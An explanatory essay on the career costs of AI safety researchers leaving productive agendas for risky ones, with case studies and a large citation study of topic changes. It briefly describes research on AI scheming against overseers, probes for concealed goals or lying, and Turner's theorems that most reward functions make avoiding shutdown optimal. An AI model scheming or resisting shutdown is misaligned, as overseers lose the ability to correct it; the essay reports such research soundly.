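# Career costs of leaving successful research for risky research in AI safety

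## What makes one line of AI safety research safer for a career than another?

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Technical work includes getting models to follow instructions, giving them acceptable values, containing models that nobody can yet trust, and finding out what a model can do before it does it. Arb Research's annual review of this technical work covers research that aims to prevent large unintended harm from future systems, and excludes policy, strategy and deliberate misuse.

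Researchers in the field organise their work around agendas, lines of research that each pursue one approach to one problem over years. Some agendas produce results steadily. A risky agenda will probably fail, or produce nothing visible for years, but would matter greatly if it succeeded. Researchers with a productive, well-regarded agenda sometimes come to believe that a risky one matters more, and consider moving most of their effort to it. How much they could lose by switching depends heavily on their track record (the papers, citations, posts, tools and past grants by which others judge them) and on the credit and attention that peers, employers and funders give them for it.

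### Where the work happens, and how many people do it

The list of safety organisations in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) is fairly representative of the field. It covers AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta), non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and individual researchers. Some of these researchers live on grants and have no employer.

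Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that AI safety research is increasingly done in companies and non-profits, which have more resources than universities and move faster. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, far more than a computer science department can afford. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told the outlet that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models, though some company staff report hardly more access than academics have. The non-profits depend mostly on donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks causes by how much good a donation can do. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also the main funder of Transformer and paid for Arb Research's review.

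Nobody has a good count of AI safety jobs, but rough tallies for 2025 put a little over a thousand people in full-time roles, somewhat more than half of them technical. A newer count, from March 2026, covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to give the columnist Parmy Olson any figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, with 119 of the 373 at Anthropic. Three of the companies said the estimates were too low but gave no others, and xAI did not reply. Arb Research estimates more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" for just one activity, the routine tuning of models' behaviour after their initial training, which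 is more than Glass.ai's total for all safety work at the four companies. The disagreement is mostly about whether ordinary product work on a model's behaviour counts as safety.

Publications show the growth better. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. But most people who write safety papers have published little on the subject. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied twelve conferences over the same years and found 9,634 authors whose papers there were purely about safety. Only 1,233 of them had written two or more, so a second paper already sets a researcher apart. These figures somewhat overstate the share of people who write only one safety paper, because someone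 with many papers is more likely to touch on AI ethics at some point and so be left out of the "pure" group.

### Where recognition comes from

In most sciences, researchers earn recognition mainly through peer-reviewed papers. AI safety researchers can publish these at the big machine learning conferences, but many people in the field find the process slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in frontier research. So researchers post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. By the time a conference meets, its big papers have usually already circulated on social media, and Adam Gleave of the non-profit FAR.AI said this weakens the incentive to publish there.

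Some researchers write a forum post instead of a paper. Many alignment researchers read and argue on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of the rationalist community. To join its stricter offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, an applicant has to earn the trust of existing members, typically by first posting good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient.

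A researcher's career also depends on opinions that never appear in print. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is close to Harvard's, according to Transformer. A mentor who has watched someone work for a few months can vouch for that person's ability, which is hard to judge from a paper with eight authors. Hiring depends on acquaintance as well. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently picked people for a small team named Dovetail, said that he has to vet a stranger from scratch, while someone he already knows is far easier to take on. Other employers also see a job offer from a leading AI company as a kind of recognition.

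Working at a company can make it harder to build a public track record. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and posts, mostly for how they would look. He said it affected which projects people were willing to start, since few want to spend months on work the company may not let them publish. This is one anonymous account, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

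All this counts for little outside the field, at least where it rests on forum posts and personal trust. Krueger has written that some established academics take LessWrong writers for overconfident amateurs. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. Silva and Oduro, critics of the AI safety field, describe it as an insular community that developed mostly outside academia.

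Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of the collaborations involving a safety researcher are with other safety specialists. Ethics researchers are nearly as insular, at 68.2%. The data contain only safety and ethics papers, so they show the separation between those two communities but not how far safety researchers stand from the rest of machine learning. The trend in published papers, however, is towards greater acceptance of safety research. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety has become a very hot topic in computer science departments.

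Employers and funders value the same track record differently. A conference paper counts with both university hiring committees and safety non-profits. A much-admired sequence of forum posts may get its author a grant or a job in Berkeley but mean almost nothing to a university hiring committee.

### Two agendas after two years

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Its ambitious form aims for full understanding, while its pragmatic form aims only for usable results and is one of the field's best examples of a fast agenda. According to the entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), practitioners take a concrete safety problem, such as detecting a goal that a model conceals, and work on it with lightweight tools. One such tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a network's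 internal activity to predict, for instance, whether the model is lying. Another is steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to that activity and see whether the behaviour changes. They check their progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. The entry lists an estimated 30 to 60 full-time equivalents working on the agenda.

Work on evaluations, or tests of what models can and will do, also produces frequent papers. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 34 papers on capability evaluations and another 13 on how well models carry out long tasks on their own.

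Agent foundations is much slower. It is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and reasoning are, which its practitioners hope will help align AI far more capable than today's. Altair's group works on it. A correction to the group's entry in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) gives its aim as understanding the nature of alignment problems by formalising them, so that other researchers can avoid, postpone or solve them more effectively. Any payoff therefore depends on other people's work. The same correction puts the group at about two full-time equivalents over 2024 and describes its output that year as "mostly exposition but it's early days".

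Suppose two people of equal ability start in the same month, one in each agenda. After two years, the interpretability researcher has probably finished several projects. Some of them failed, but a probe that misses deception on a clear test is still a result that can be published as a post or a short paper. The researcher also has code that other people can run, and probably some well-known co-authors. "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives," a paper in the pragmatic interpretability entry, has thirty-five authors, including several of Anthropic's most prominent researchers. A former manager can describe the work to an employer in two sentences.

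An agent foundations researcher may have some expository writing, a few definitions, and perhaps a theorem whose relevance to real systems is still unclear. Very few people can judge the quality of this work, and an employer who cannot follow the mathematics has to rely on their judgment. Conference publications do not help much, because the three largest machine learning conferences have accepted only a couple of dozen agent foundations papers since 2019, compared with hundreds on interpretability. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the theorists, who often do not write for those conferences.

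Much of the difference depends on legibility. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. His examples of illegible problems, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, include the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy and the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. He adds that researchers and funders are also more likely to overlook problems that leaders cannot see. For a career, it helps to apply the idea to progress as well, because a problem can be legible when progress on it is not. Most people can see why it would matter if an AI resisted being switched off, but hardly anyone can tell whether this year's theory of agency has brought a solution closer.

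Even people who look for illegible work have trouble finding it. Arb Research tries to include it but concedes that its review will "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which one can already write a paper. New researchers use such reviews to learn their options, so illegible agendas also attract fewer recruits. Some people in the field even argue that the field rewards easy problems over important ones.

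A line of research is safer for a career when it is likely to produce finished work, even if that work is unpopular. Transformer describes a paper warning that research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its overseers, risks repeating the errors of the people who tried to teach language to apes fifty years ago. That is an awkward message to bring to a close-knit community, but the project was fairly safe because it could be finished and readers could check the argument whether or not they liked it. The paper might also find a warmer audience elsewhere. Ambitious interpretability drew many trainees but is riskier, because researchers may never fully understand a large network. If they fail, they may have nothing to show any audience.

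The popularity of a line of research also changes. In the same week as Transformer's report, Google DeepMind effectively pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Frequent results protect a researcher fairly well against such a change, since they keep their finished papers and engineering skill, but their next employer may not want the same kind of work.

### What a switch can cost, and to whom

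A researcher who switches can lose expertise, standing, income and confidence, and the losses do not always come together.

Researchers lose less of their expertise when they move to a similar line of work. Someone with three years in interpretability knows which experiments tend to fail, what an odd-looking plot usually means and whose code to trust. Little of that helps with a proof about what it means for a system to have a goal. They would lose much less by moving to evaluations, because the models, the programming and many of the habits stay the same.

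Researchers who change topics keep part of their standing, which is the recognition others already give them. Altair's remark about applicants applies here, because people still know a well-connected researcher who has a new agenda. The recognition tied to the old topic fades, including invitations to speak and interest from students who want to learn the method.

Income depends more on the institution than on the topic. A company researcher whose employer allows the new research may lose no money, but one who has to leave for a university or a grant can lose most of their salary. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of median technical pay at OpenAI.

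Confidence is a researcher's own belief that they are good at the work. It can collapse even while their standing with others holds up. Frequent results help sustain it. On a slow agenda, a year without results feels much the same whether the idea is wrong or merely unfinished, and a researcher who used to get praise every few months may conclude that the fault is theirs. Outsiders cannot observe this loss of confidence, so most of the evidence comes from personal accounts, such as that of Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind.

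What a person loses by switching also depends on where they start. Somebody who switches within AI safety keeps their contacts, their forum reputation and often the same funder, and mainly loses expertise in the old topic and the standing that came with it. A physicist or security engineer who enters from outside may bring useful skills but have years of citations that count for little with people who have never read the journals. Entry is easier than it might seem. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that pay a stipend, cover costs or charge nothing. Several are specifically for career-changers, and most require neither a doctorate nor earlier machine learning publications. However, they offer beginners' places, so a senior person who takes one gives up seniority for a while.

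A newcomer has no agenda to leave, but still gives something up by choosing a risky one. A student who begins with agent foundations forgoes the papers and the mentor's recommendation that a faster agenda would probably have brought, at the stage when a first paper helps most with getting hired. The supply of places also steers newcomers toward faster agendas. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 about why academics were moving into mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A beginner who follows the advisors and the grants may not compare that agenda with a riskier one until they have a track record to lose.

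## What do researchers who changed direction say about the cost?

Researchers rarely explain in public why they left a line of work that was going well. Perhaps the fullest account in AI safety comes from Alex Turner, who finished a doctorate on alignment in 2022 and reviewed it in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (Turner, 2022). He began with his mistakes, one of which was working on his two best-known topics long after he should have stopped.

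### The work that brought Turner recognition

Turner started in 2018 with impact measures. It is hard to tell an AI exactly what people want, and a robot rewarded only for cleaning a room quickly might knock over a vase. Turner hoped it would be easier to recognise and penalise drastic actions, so that an AI with only an adequate description of its task would still do little damage. He treated impact as a change in what the AI could go on to achieve, whereas earlier researchers had treated it as a change in the state of the world. His method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI some randomly generated side goals and subtracts reward whenever an action makes them easier or harder to reach. Pushing a crate into a corner where nothing can retrieve it can change how reachable those goals are, so the AI learns to take another route.

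The method worked in tiny grid worlds. He then tried it in a larger, chaotic game where the AI had to destroy red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns that nobody had told it to avoid. Giving the AI one random side goal was enough to make it careful with the patterns.

From 2019 he also worked on power-seeking. People who worry about advanced AI had long argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, since it can achieve very little once it is off. Turner wanted to prove this. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where going left leads to shutdown and going right lets it settle in any one of three rooms. If nothing favours any of the four outcomes over the others, the agent's preferred outcome will be on the right for three goals out of four. Turner's theorems extend this sort of reasoning to a wide class of environments, in which most reward functions make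 it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep many options open.

His work on each topic earned a spotlight, an honour given to a small share of accepted papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. He had found academic writing hard and was proud of both spotlights. By the end he had proved 281 theorems.

### Why he thinks he stayed too long

In his review, Turner calls attainable utility preservation "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is AI that can match people at most kinds of work). When a reader asked why, he answered that the method only changes the rewards an AI gets in training, and nobody knows how to reliably control a trained system's goals through rewards. He said anyone who did know could aim for much more than an AI that avoids side effects. He also expected the method's penalty to make an AI considerably less useful than its competitors.

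Turner was kinder about the power-seeking theory, which he called more useful than nothing. But he could not imagine anyone saying afterwards that alignment would have gone unsolved without it. One reader could imagine that, because designers might use the theory to build systems that have no incentive to seek power. The recognition also had some use beyond Turner's career. The same reader had often sent the paper to researchers at DeepMind, and thought a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for them than the older, informal essay on the subject.

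Turner's test is very strict, since hardly any single piece of research decides whether a whole field succeeds. It is more useful to ask what else he could have done with those years. He says he could have worked out how the whole alignment problem fits together, an exercise that Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, recommended to him in the summer of 2019. Turner felt uncomfortable because he did not know which problems belonged where, and he told himself that he should read more papers first, which he now considers a rationalisation. He went back to problems with clear boundaries because "it felt good to knock out new theorems".

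That pleasure does not depend on praise. A researcher who finishes a proof knows the day went well even if no one reads it, while a researcher with a half-finished picture of the whole problem mostly sees what is missing. Turner might have stayed with his theorems even if other people had cared less about them.

Other people's opinions did matter to him, though. He began with little confidence in his credentials and decided to earn respect first, since other people's feedback was then a better guide than his own taste. This was a reasonable plan for a beginner, but he did not notice how much it came to influence him. He worried about upvotes and winning arguments, and feared that a commenter would find the one gap in a post and use it to discredit the whole thing. He studied subjects such as topology partly because he felt obliged to know as much as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Paul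 Christiano, three well-known figures in the field. When a high-status person wrote something confusing, he assumed that he had misread it.

In a comment under the review, Turner wrote that praise kept this going. He learned mathematics to be more like Yudkowsky, and people on LessWrong praised him for it. He thinks the praise strengthened his wish to be like Yudkowsky as well as his habit of studying mathematics, so that over time he cared more about respect and less about solving alignment.

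Turner lists these social motives separately from his decision to stay on the old topics, so we can't conclude that status kept him there. But they could easily have made leaving harder, because a new agenda starts out as a set of arguments full of gaps, and someone with his fear of criticism would be reluctant to publish those.

He also admits that he hid his doubts from himself. In 2022 he became hopeful about a new idea and suddenly had little hope for the older approaches, although the new idea had given him no specific objection to them. He suspects that he had been clinging to the belief that they could work, and could give it up only once he had another reason for hope. If he is right, researchers may find it hard to judge their current agenda honestly until they have a promising alternative.

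### A 5% chance of being right

The new idea came from Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Pope asked why neuroscientists, who understand the brain's reward system, do not stimulate their own. Evolution had no chance to prepare people for that temptation, yet neuroscientists resist it. Pope thought that the way people acquire values during their lives might therefore show how to give an AI values that hold up in new situations.

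This grew into shard theory, which holds that people and trained AI systems have many goals, or "shards", that different situations activate, rather than one fixed goal that explains everything they do. Pope later defended it on Filan's podcast, AXRP, where he compared alignment to copying a painting. A camera records the colours more exactly than a human copyist, but the copyist reproduces things that nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushwork. Since nobody can list everything that matters in human values, Pope would rather reproduce the process that creates them. Filan objected that engineers usually decide what properties they want in an artefact and then design it to have them. Pope doubted that anyone can do this with an AI's goals.

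After a few days, Turner felt that Pope was broadly right, but he noticed that he was not letting himself think so because believing that anyone could solve alignment seemed insufficiently sceptical. He gave the idea about a 5% chance of being a direct and fairly short path to a solution, and about a 95% chance of making him look a little silly. He decided that a 5% chance of something so important was easily worth some embarrassment, and began to promote the idea before he could defend every part of it. In earlier years he would have thought it prudent to keep quiet until he had filled the gaps.

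This argument does not depend on accurate numbers. At 1% he would presumably have reached the same conclusion, because he had so little to lose. Turner was weighing whether to speak up for an idea, which might lower his standing somewhat on a forum. He did not include the years of work the idea might take, or the papers he would not write in that time. He also had two spotlights and a postdoctoral position waiting for him at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. One reader of the review saw the episode as a success for the cautious approach Turner was criticising, because he had built credibility by being careful and could now choose where to use it.

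### What became of the bet

Turner worked on shard theory from February to December 2022. He then moved to experiments, partly because AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect on it, and partly because he was tired of arguing on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that people adopt a theory more readily after its author has used it to do something they cannot.

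Turner got such a result within weeks. His team studied a small neural network that moved a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. Shard theory suggested that the network would have several goals, active in different situations, and the team looked for them. Turner found that he could make the network ignore the cheese by altering its internal activity. He and his students then steered a language model. For example, they made its text more positive by using the difference between its activity on the words "Love" and "Hate". He called the patterns they used steering vectors, a term that other researchers had introduced the year before. By his account, the work inspired dozens of papers by others. Later, at Google DeepMind, he and a colleague tried to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with steering vectors and failed.

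Nobody has solved alignment with shard theory, which is the outcome Turner originally thought more likely. In October 2024 he still thought the theory broadly correct and hoped to supervise a formal version one day. But he said that he and Pope had never got far into its most interesting questions, because they had underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basic intuitions. Working on shard theory seems not to have harmed his career. By November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and mentored younger researchers through MATS.

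A risky agenda can fail at its main aim and still leave its author with a useful technique, as Turner's did. It helped that he gave the agenda up quickly and that the theory suggested an experiment he could run in a month. We can't tell how much his earlier papers protected him, since he had them throughout.

Turner risked his income in two career decisions, but neither had much to do with his choice between alignment agendas. In 2018 he was a doctoral student in computational chemistry and wanted to work on AI safety. He remembers thinking that he would rather get expelled than miss an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and he looked for a new advisor without worrying about the funding.

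Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), he wrote that he left because Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon that set no binding limits on the use of its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had no job to go to, but wrote that it "was not a hard decision". Readers left admiring comments on a longer version, *Why I left Google DeepMind*. One pointed out that other people in his position might be less financially prepared, and thought they would be braver if they could see a major safety organisation paying for his next project.

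Turner resigned in protest, for reasons unrelated to how promising his research was, but the resignation is still a useful comparison with his change of agenda in 2022. Changing agendas put some of his standing at risk but left him with a place to work. Resigning cost him his salary immediately, although his standing among LessWrong readers, if anything, rose.

### Running out of money before building a track record

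The independent researcher who publishes as rmoehn had a much harder time. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he described trying to enter the field for four years with only nine months of funding, which Paul Christiano provided between January 2019 and January 2020. rmoehn then applied to two funds, and both rejected him.

He had no successful agenda to leave, and his account is mostly about why he never developed one. He studied whether learning systems resist interruption. He then began programming a planning algorithm because he hoped it would get him hired at one organisation. He applied to a second organisation, did not get the job, and improved its software anyway. Later he wrote up 23 possible research projects, picked one and ran some experiments. Each change of topic meant new background reading, and by 2020 he was learning the basics of machine learning for the third time.

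His grant had been $5,000 a month, well below what a software developer could earn. He had to pay his own social insurance from it and save for periods without funding. For much of the remaining time, he supported himself with part-time work. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from the places where alignment researchers meet, and did not want to move for family reasons. A research camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find money to cover his living expenses during the camp.

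rmoehn thought his results had not been good enough to make Christiano continue, and that he did not know enough people who could have vouched for him to the two funds. The two problems made each other worse. He needed money to have time for research and for meeting people, and he needed results and contacts to get money. Turner had the opposite experience, since an advisor, an internship and a postdoctoral position each gave him time to produce work that helped with the next step.

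rmoehn wrote that research always left him doubting that he was doing anything useful, whereas when he develops software he knows whether it works. More feedback would have helped, but he needed more time and contacts to get it. He planned to return to software, and after four years of doing what he thought he should, he wanted to try what he enjoyed.

He did not think the four years were wasted. He had made friends in the field and learned a lot, and he insisted that people had treated him well. A few months later he coordinated applications for another research camp, so he had not left the field completely.

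### Moving with an eminent record

Yoshua Bengio was in a very different position from rmoehn. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes him as the most-cited living computer scientist, and he holds the Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. He earned both through deep learning, the approach behind today's AI systems, before he turned to AI safety. In 2023 he testified to the US Senate about AI's threat to democracy and national security, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI.

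A failed agenda could hardly make Bengio unemployable. He would keep his prize and citations, and the standing he earned with his earlier work gives him an audience for the new work. If the change was hard for him, it was probably because warning about advanced AI meant questioning the consequences of research to which he had given most of his life, and recognition does not make that easier.

Daniel Murfet gave up tenure, a more tangible loss. His MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, says he was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne until early 2025, when he left to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. The announcement of a newer organisation, *Sequent*, which lists him among its founders, says he "left tenure" to do it. Tenure is close to a guarantee of employment for life, and a mathematician who gives it up may not get it back.

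But Murfet did not have to start again. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how neural networks learn, and algebraic geometry was one of his specialities. He had also turned to learning theory while he was still at Melbourne, so he seems to have changed topic with a professor's salary and security, and given up the job only when there was an organisation for him to join. Neither page records how he felt about the change or what he earned before and after.

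Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left Google DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. That sacrifice turned out to be temporary. He now plans to concentrate on alignment, with a range of different bets, though he says none of them is "all that likely to work". An institute can accept such odds more easily than one person can, because if nine of its ten projects fail, it still has the tenth. A researcher who chose one of the nine has spent several years on a project that failed.

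### How far to trust hindsight

rmoehn added dated notes to his account, and they show how quickly an explanation can change. Two weeks after he first published it, he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake had probably been to chase results and jobs from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning. By December 2020 he thought that trying to produce results might have been fine after all, provided that he had stayed in one area. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming languages, which already interested him, over machine learning, which had seemed more relevant to alignment. In May 2021 he added that staying in one area would have let him keep building relationships there.

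Every version of his account includes the same jobs he did not get and the same months without funding. Only his explanation for them changed, and he could not test it because he could not repeat the four years with more study or fewer topics. Readers can reasonably rely on such an account for what happened and how it felt, but they have much less reason to rely on the advice its author draws from it.

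Turner's judgement of his old work changed too. In 2022 he dismissed attainable utility preservation for advanced AI. By October 2024 he thought it might one day help AI agents to check with their users before doing anything drastic, though he added that simply asking the agent to check might work as well. He became more critical of his power-seeking papers. He still found the mathematics beautiful, but he sometimes imagined retracting the best-known paper. Its theorems describe systems that behave optimally for a given reward, and he had come to believe training an AI with rewards does not usually produce a system that seeks reward. He worried that people would read the paper as a forecast of how real systems behave.

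The timing of the 2022 review also matters, because Turner judged his old agenda harshly when he was most excited about shard theory, which he stopped working on before the end of the year. Perhaps having a better idea let him see the weaknesses of the old one. But new enthusiasm can also make old work look worse than it is, and it is hard for the researcher to tell which has happened.

One reader doubted that most of Turner's mistakes were mistakes. The reader argued that a new doctoral student who is confused by an expert has usually misunderstood something, so it makes sense to defer. As students learn more, they catch more real errors and can trust themselves more. On this view, Turner stopped deferring at about the normal time, and a beginner who copied his 2022 confidence from the first day would do worse. Turner replied to a similar comment that studying mathematics had not been wrong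 in itself, but that he had done it for the wrong reasons, which then shaped what he wanted later.

The reader's objection is strongest for deference and catching up on what others already knew. It is a much weaker excuse for the years Turner spent on familiar problems after Filan had suggested a harder one, when he already had the skills to try it.

Nobody can tell from a handful of stories like these how often a change of direction goes badly. A few interpretability researchers, including Daniel Tan and Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, have also explained their own changes publicly. But people who switched and then dropped out of research have little reason to write about it, and those who considered switching but stayed may not think they have a story to tell. Those who do publish tend to have an audience already, or at least to be comfortable with public self-criticism, which can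 itself earn respect on LessWrong. Even rmoehn, who left without a job in the field, wrote his most popular post on the site about leaving.

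## How much recognition do scientists lose when they change topic?

Publication databases record what scientists published before and after changing topic, and how often other researchers cited it. Citations are a crude measure of recognition, but they exist for tens of millions of papers, so they can show what usually happens, which a few personal accounts cannot.

The largest study of this kind is *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), which covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million patents. Hill and colleagues found that researchers' new work tends to have less impact the further it is from their earlier work, an effect they call the pivot penalty.

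### Measuring how far a researcher has moved

A researcher who keeps citing the same journals is probably still working on much the same thing. For each new paper, Hill and colleagues therefore list the journals that the author's papers cited over the previous three years, with the share of references that went to each. They make the same list for the new paper and compare the two. If $p$ is the list of past shares and $n$ the list of new ones, then

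$$\text{pivot size} = 1 - \frac{p \cdot n}{|p|\,|n|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. The numerator multiplies the two shares for each journal and adds the results, and the denominator corrects for how concentrated each list is. Pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the old journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them.

Suppose there are only three journals. An author used to take 80% of references from the first, 20% from the second and none from the third, so the past shares are (0.8, 0.2, 0). The new paper takes 20% from the first and 80% from the third, so its shares are (0.2, 0, 0.8). Only the first journal is on both lists, so the numerator is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The denominator is 0.68. Dividing gives about 0.24, so the pivot size is about 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

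Pivot sizes in real papers cover almost the whole range. Hill and colleagues give three examples from 2020, all about COVID-19, with pivot sizes of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95. When a paper has several authors, the main analysis uses the average of the authors' pivot sizes.

The study excludes papers with fewer than five references and authors with fewer than five works, because the comparison requires some earlier work. Its results are therefore of little use to a student choosing a first research agenda.

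### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues count a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. The hit rate was 7.4% for papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% for those with the largest. It would be about 5% for both if pivoting made no difference.

The gap in average citations is similar. Papers with the smallest pivots got about 30% more citations than the mean for their field and year, and papers with the largest got about 55% fewer. Relative to that mean, papers with the largest pivots therefore got roughly a third as many citations as those with the smallest.

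Large pivots don't generally improve a scientist's chance of extraordinary success, at least when success is measured in citations. Many people would accept a lower average result for a better chance of such success, but if large pivots offered that trade, they would be common among the most cited papers, even though most of them do badly. Hill and colleagues found that they are even scarcer among the top 1% and 0.1% of papers than among the top 5%. A particular risky agenda could still be very successful.

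These figures leave out papers that never got published. To see how many there were, Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints released between 2015 and 2018. Journals eventually published virtually all of those with the smallest pivots but only about two-thirds of those with the largest. Counting the unpublished third as failures would lower the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2% to about 1.5%. That is a rough figure, since the two numbers come from different years. (Hill and colleagues write in their supplement that the rate ends up "two-thirds lower", but by their own formula it falls by one-third.)

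### Whether moving causes the loss

Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with other papers by the same person, which removes any lasting differences between researchers in ability, training or fame. The gap became smaller, so part of the raw gap arises because less successful scientists change topic more often, but a penalty remained.

However, large pivots are often temporary. A statistician who spends a summer helping a friend analyse medical data will probably get a very high pivot score, and then go back to statistics. People tend to put less work into such side projects and are less likely to follow them up or give talks about them. A comparison within one person's work can't separate the effect of treating the work as a side project from the effect of changing topic.

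Retractions give better evidence, because scientists who were building on a retracted paper have a reason to change topic at a time they did not choose. Hill and colleagues identified 164,988 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction, including 18,505 who had done so at least twice. They excluded the people who wrote the retracted papers, whose reputations might suffer directly. The comparison group was about 163,000 researchers with similar publication records who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

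After the retractions, the exposed researchers moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group did, and the impact of their papers fell. This is fairly strong evidence that being forced off a topic reduces the impact of a researcher's work. It is weaker evidence about the effect of changing topic itself, because a retraction also undermines the researcher's earlier work. Someone whose last three papers relied on a false result would probably lose citations even without changing topic. Researchers who choose to leave a sound research agenda don't have that problem, and they can also choose when to leave.

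Scientists in many fields started working on COVID-19 in 2020, often far from anything they had done before. Their papers were too recent to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by how often its journal had published highly cited papers over the previous twenty years. They compared COVID papers with other papers from the same year, and accounted for the researchers' earlier impact, career age, team size, new collaborators and funding. The researchers who had moved furthest still tended to publish in less prominent journals.

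This is probably the study's closest parallel to an AI safety researcher who leaves a productive agenda because another seems more important. Hardly anyone doubted in 2020 that COVID mattered, yet newcomers from distant fields still faced a penalty. But they were rushed, and most had no time to learn the subject properly. A researcher who spends a year reading before publishing might do better.

### Lost reputation and lost expertise

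Changing topic can reduce a researcher's impact because they are unknown in the new area or because their work there is worse. Well-known scientists often get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, so a researcher who moves to a field where fewer people know them could lose citations even if their work stayed just as good.

Hill and colleagues tested whether lost reputation explains the penalty for changing topic by comparing papers that the same researcher had published in the same journal in the same year. The journal's editors and regular readers presumably know the researcher equally well for each paper, so the penalty should almost vanish in this comparison if lost reputation caused all of it. The penalty was only about 26% less steep, so they think reputation explains just part of it.

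The 26% is only a rough measure of how much reputation matters. A general science journal has readers in many fields, and the biologists among them may not know of a physicist whom other physicists admire, in which case the test misses some of the effect of reputation. But a journal also rejects papers below a certain standard, so the comparison leaves out many of the weakest distant papers, which by itself would make the penalty look less steep.

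Patents also suggest that some of the loss reflects less valuable work. Hill and colleagues used estimates of a patent's value to a company, based on how the company's share price moves on the day the patent is issued. Patents were worth less when their inventors had moved further from their earlier work, and investors have little reason to care whether an inventor is well known among specialists. Scientific papers with large pivots were also less likely to be cited in patents, a rough sign that they were less useful in practice.

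If so, a researcher who switches because the new problem matters more should expect to be less good at it for a while. Better recognition from peers and funders would help their career but would not restore the lost expertise.

Changing field carries some penalty even before people have a reputation to lose. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from their last degree. After controlling for grades, test scores, the standing of the applicant's university and other factors, the average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect.

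The effect is small, and some of it may reflect sound judgement by the admissions committees. Admitted students who had changed field graduated at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time than comparable students who had not. They published about as much and were cited about as often, so their early research doesn't seem to have suffered. But they were no more likely than other students to be among the most cited, which agrees with what Hill and colleagues found for established scientists.

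A recommender from the new field seemed to reduce the admission penalty by about 74%. This difference could easily be due to chance on the main measure of distance, but it was statistically significant on the two alternative measures.

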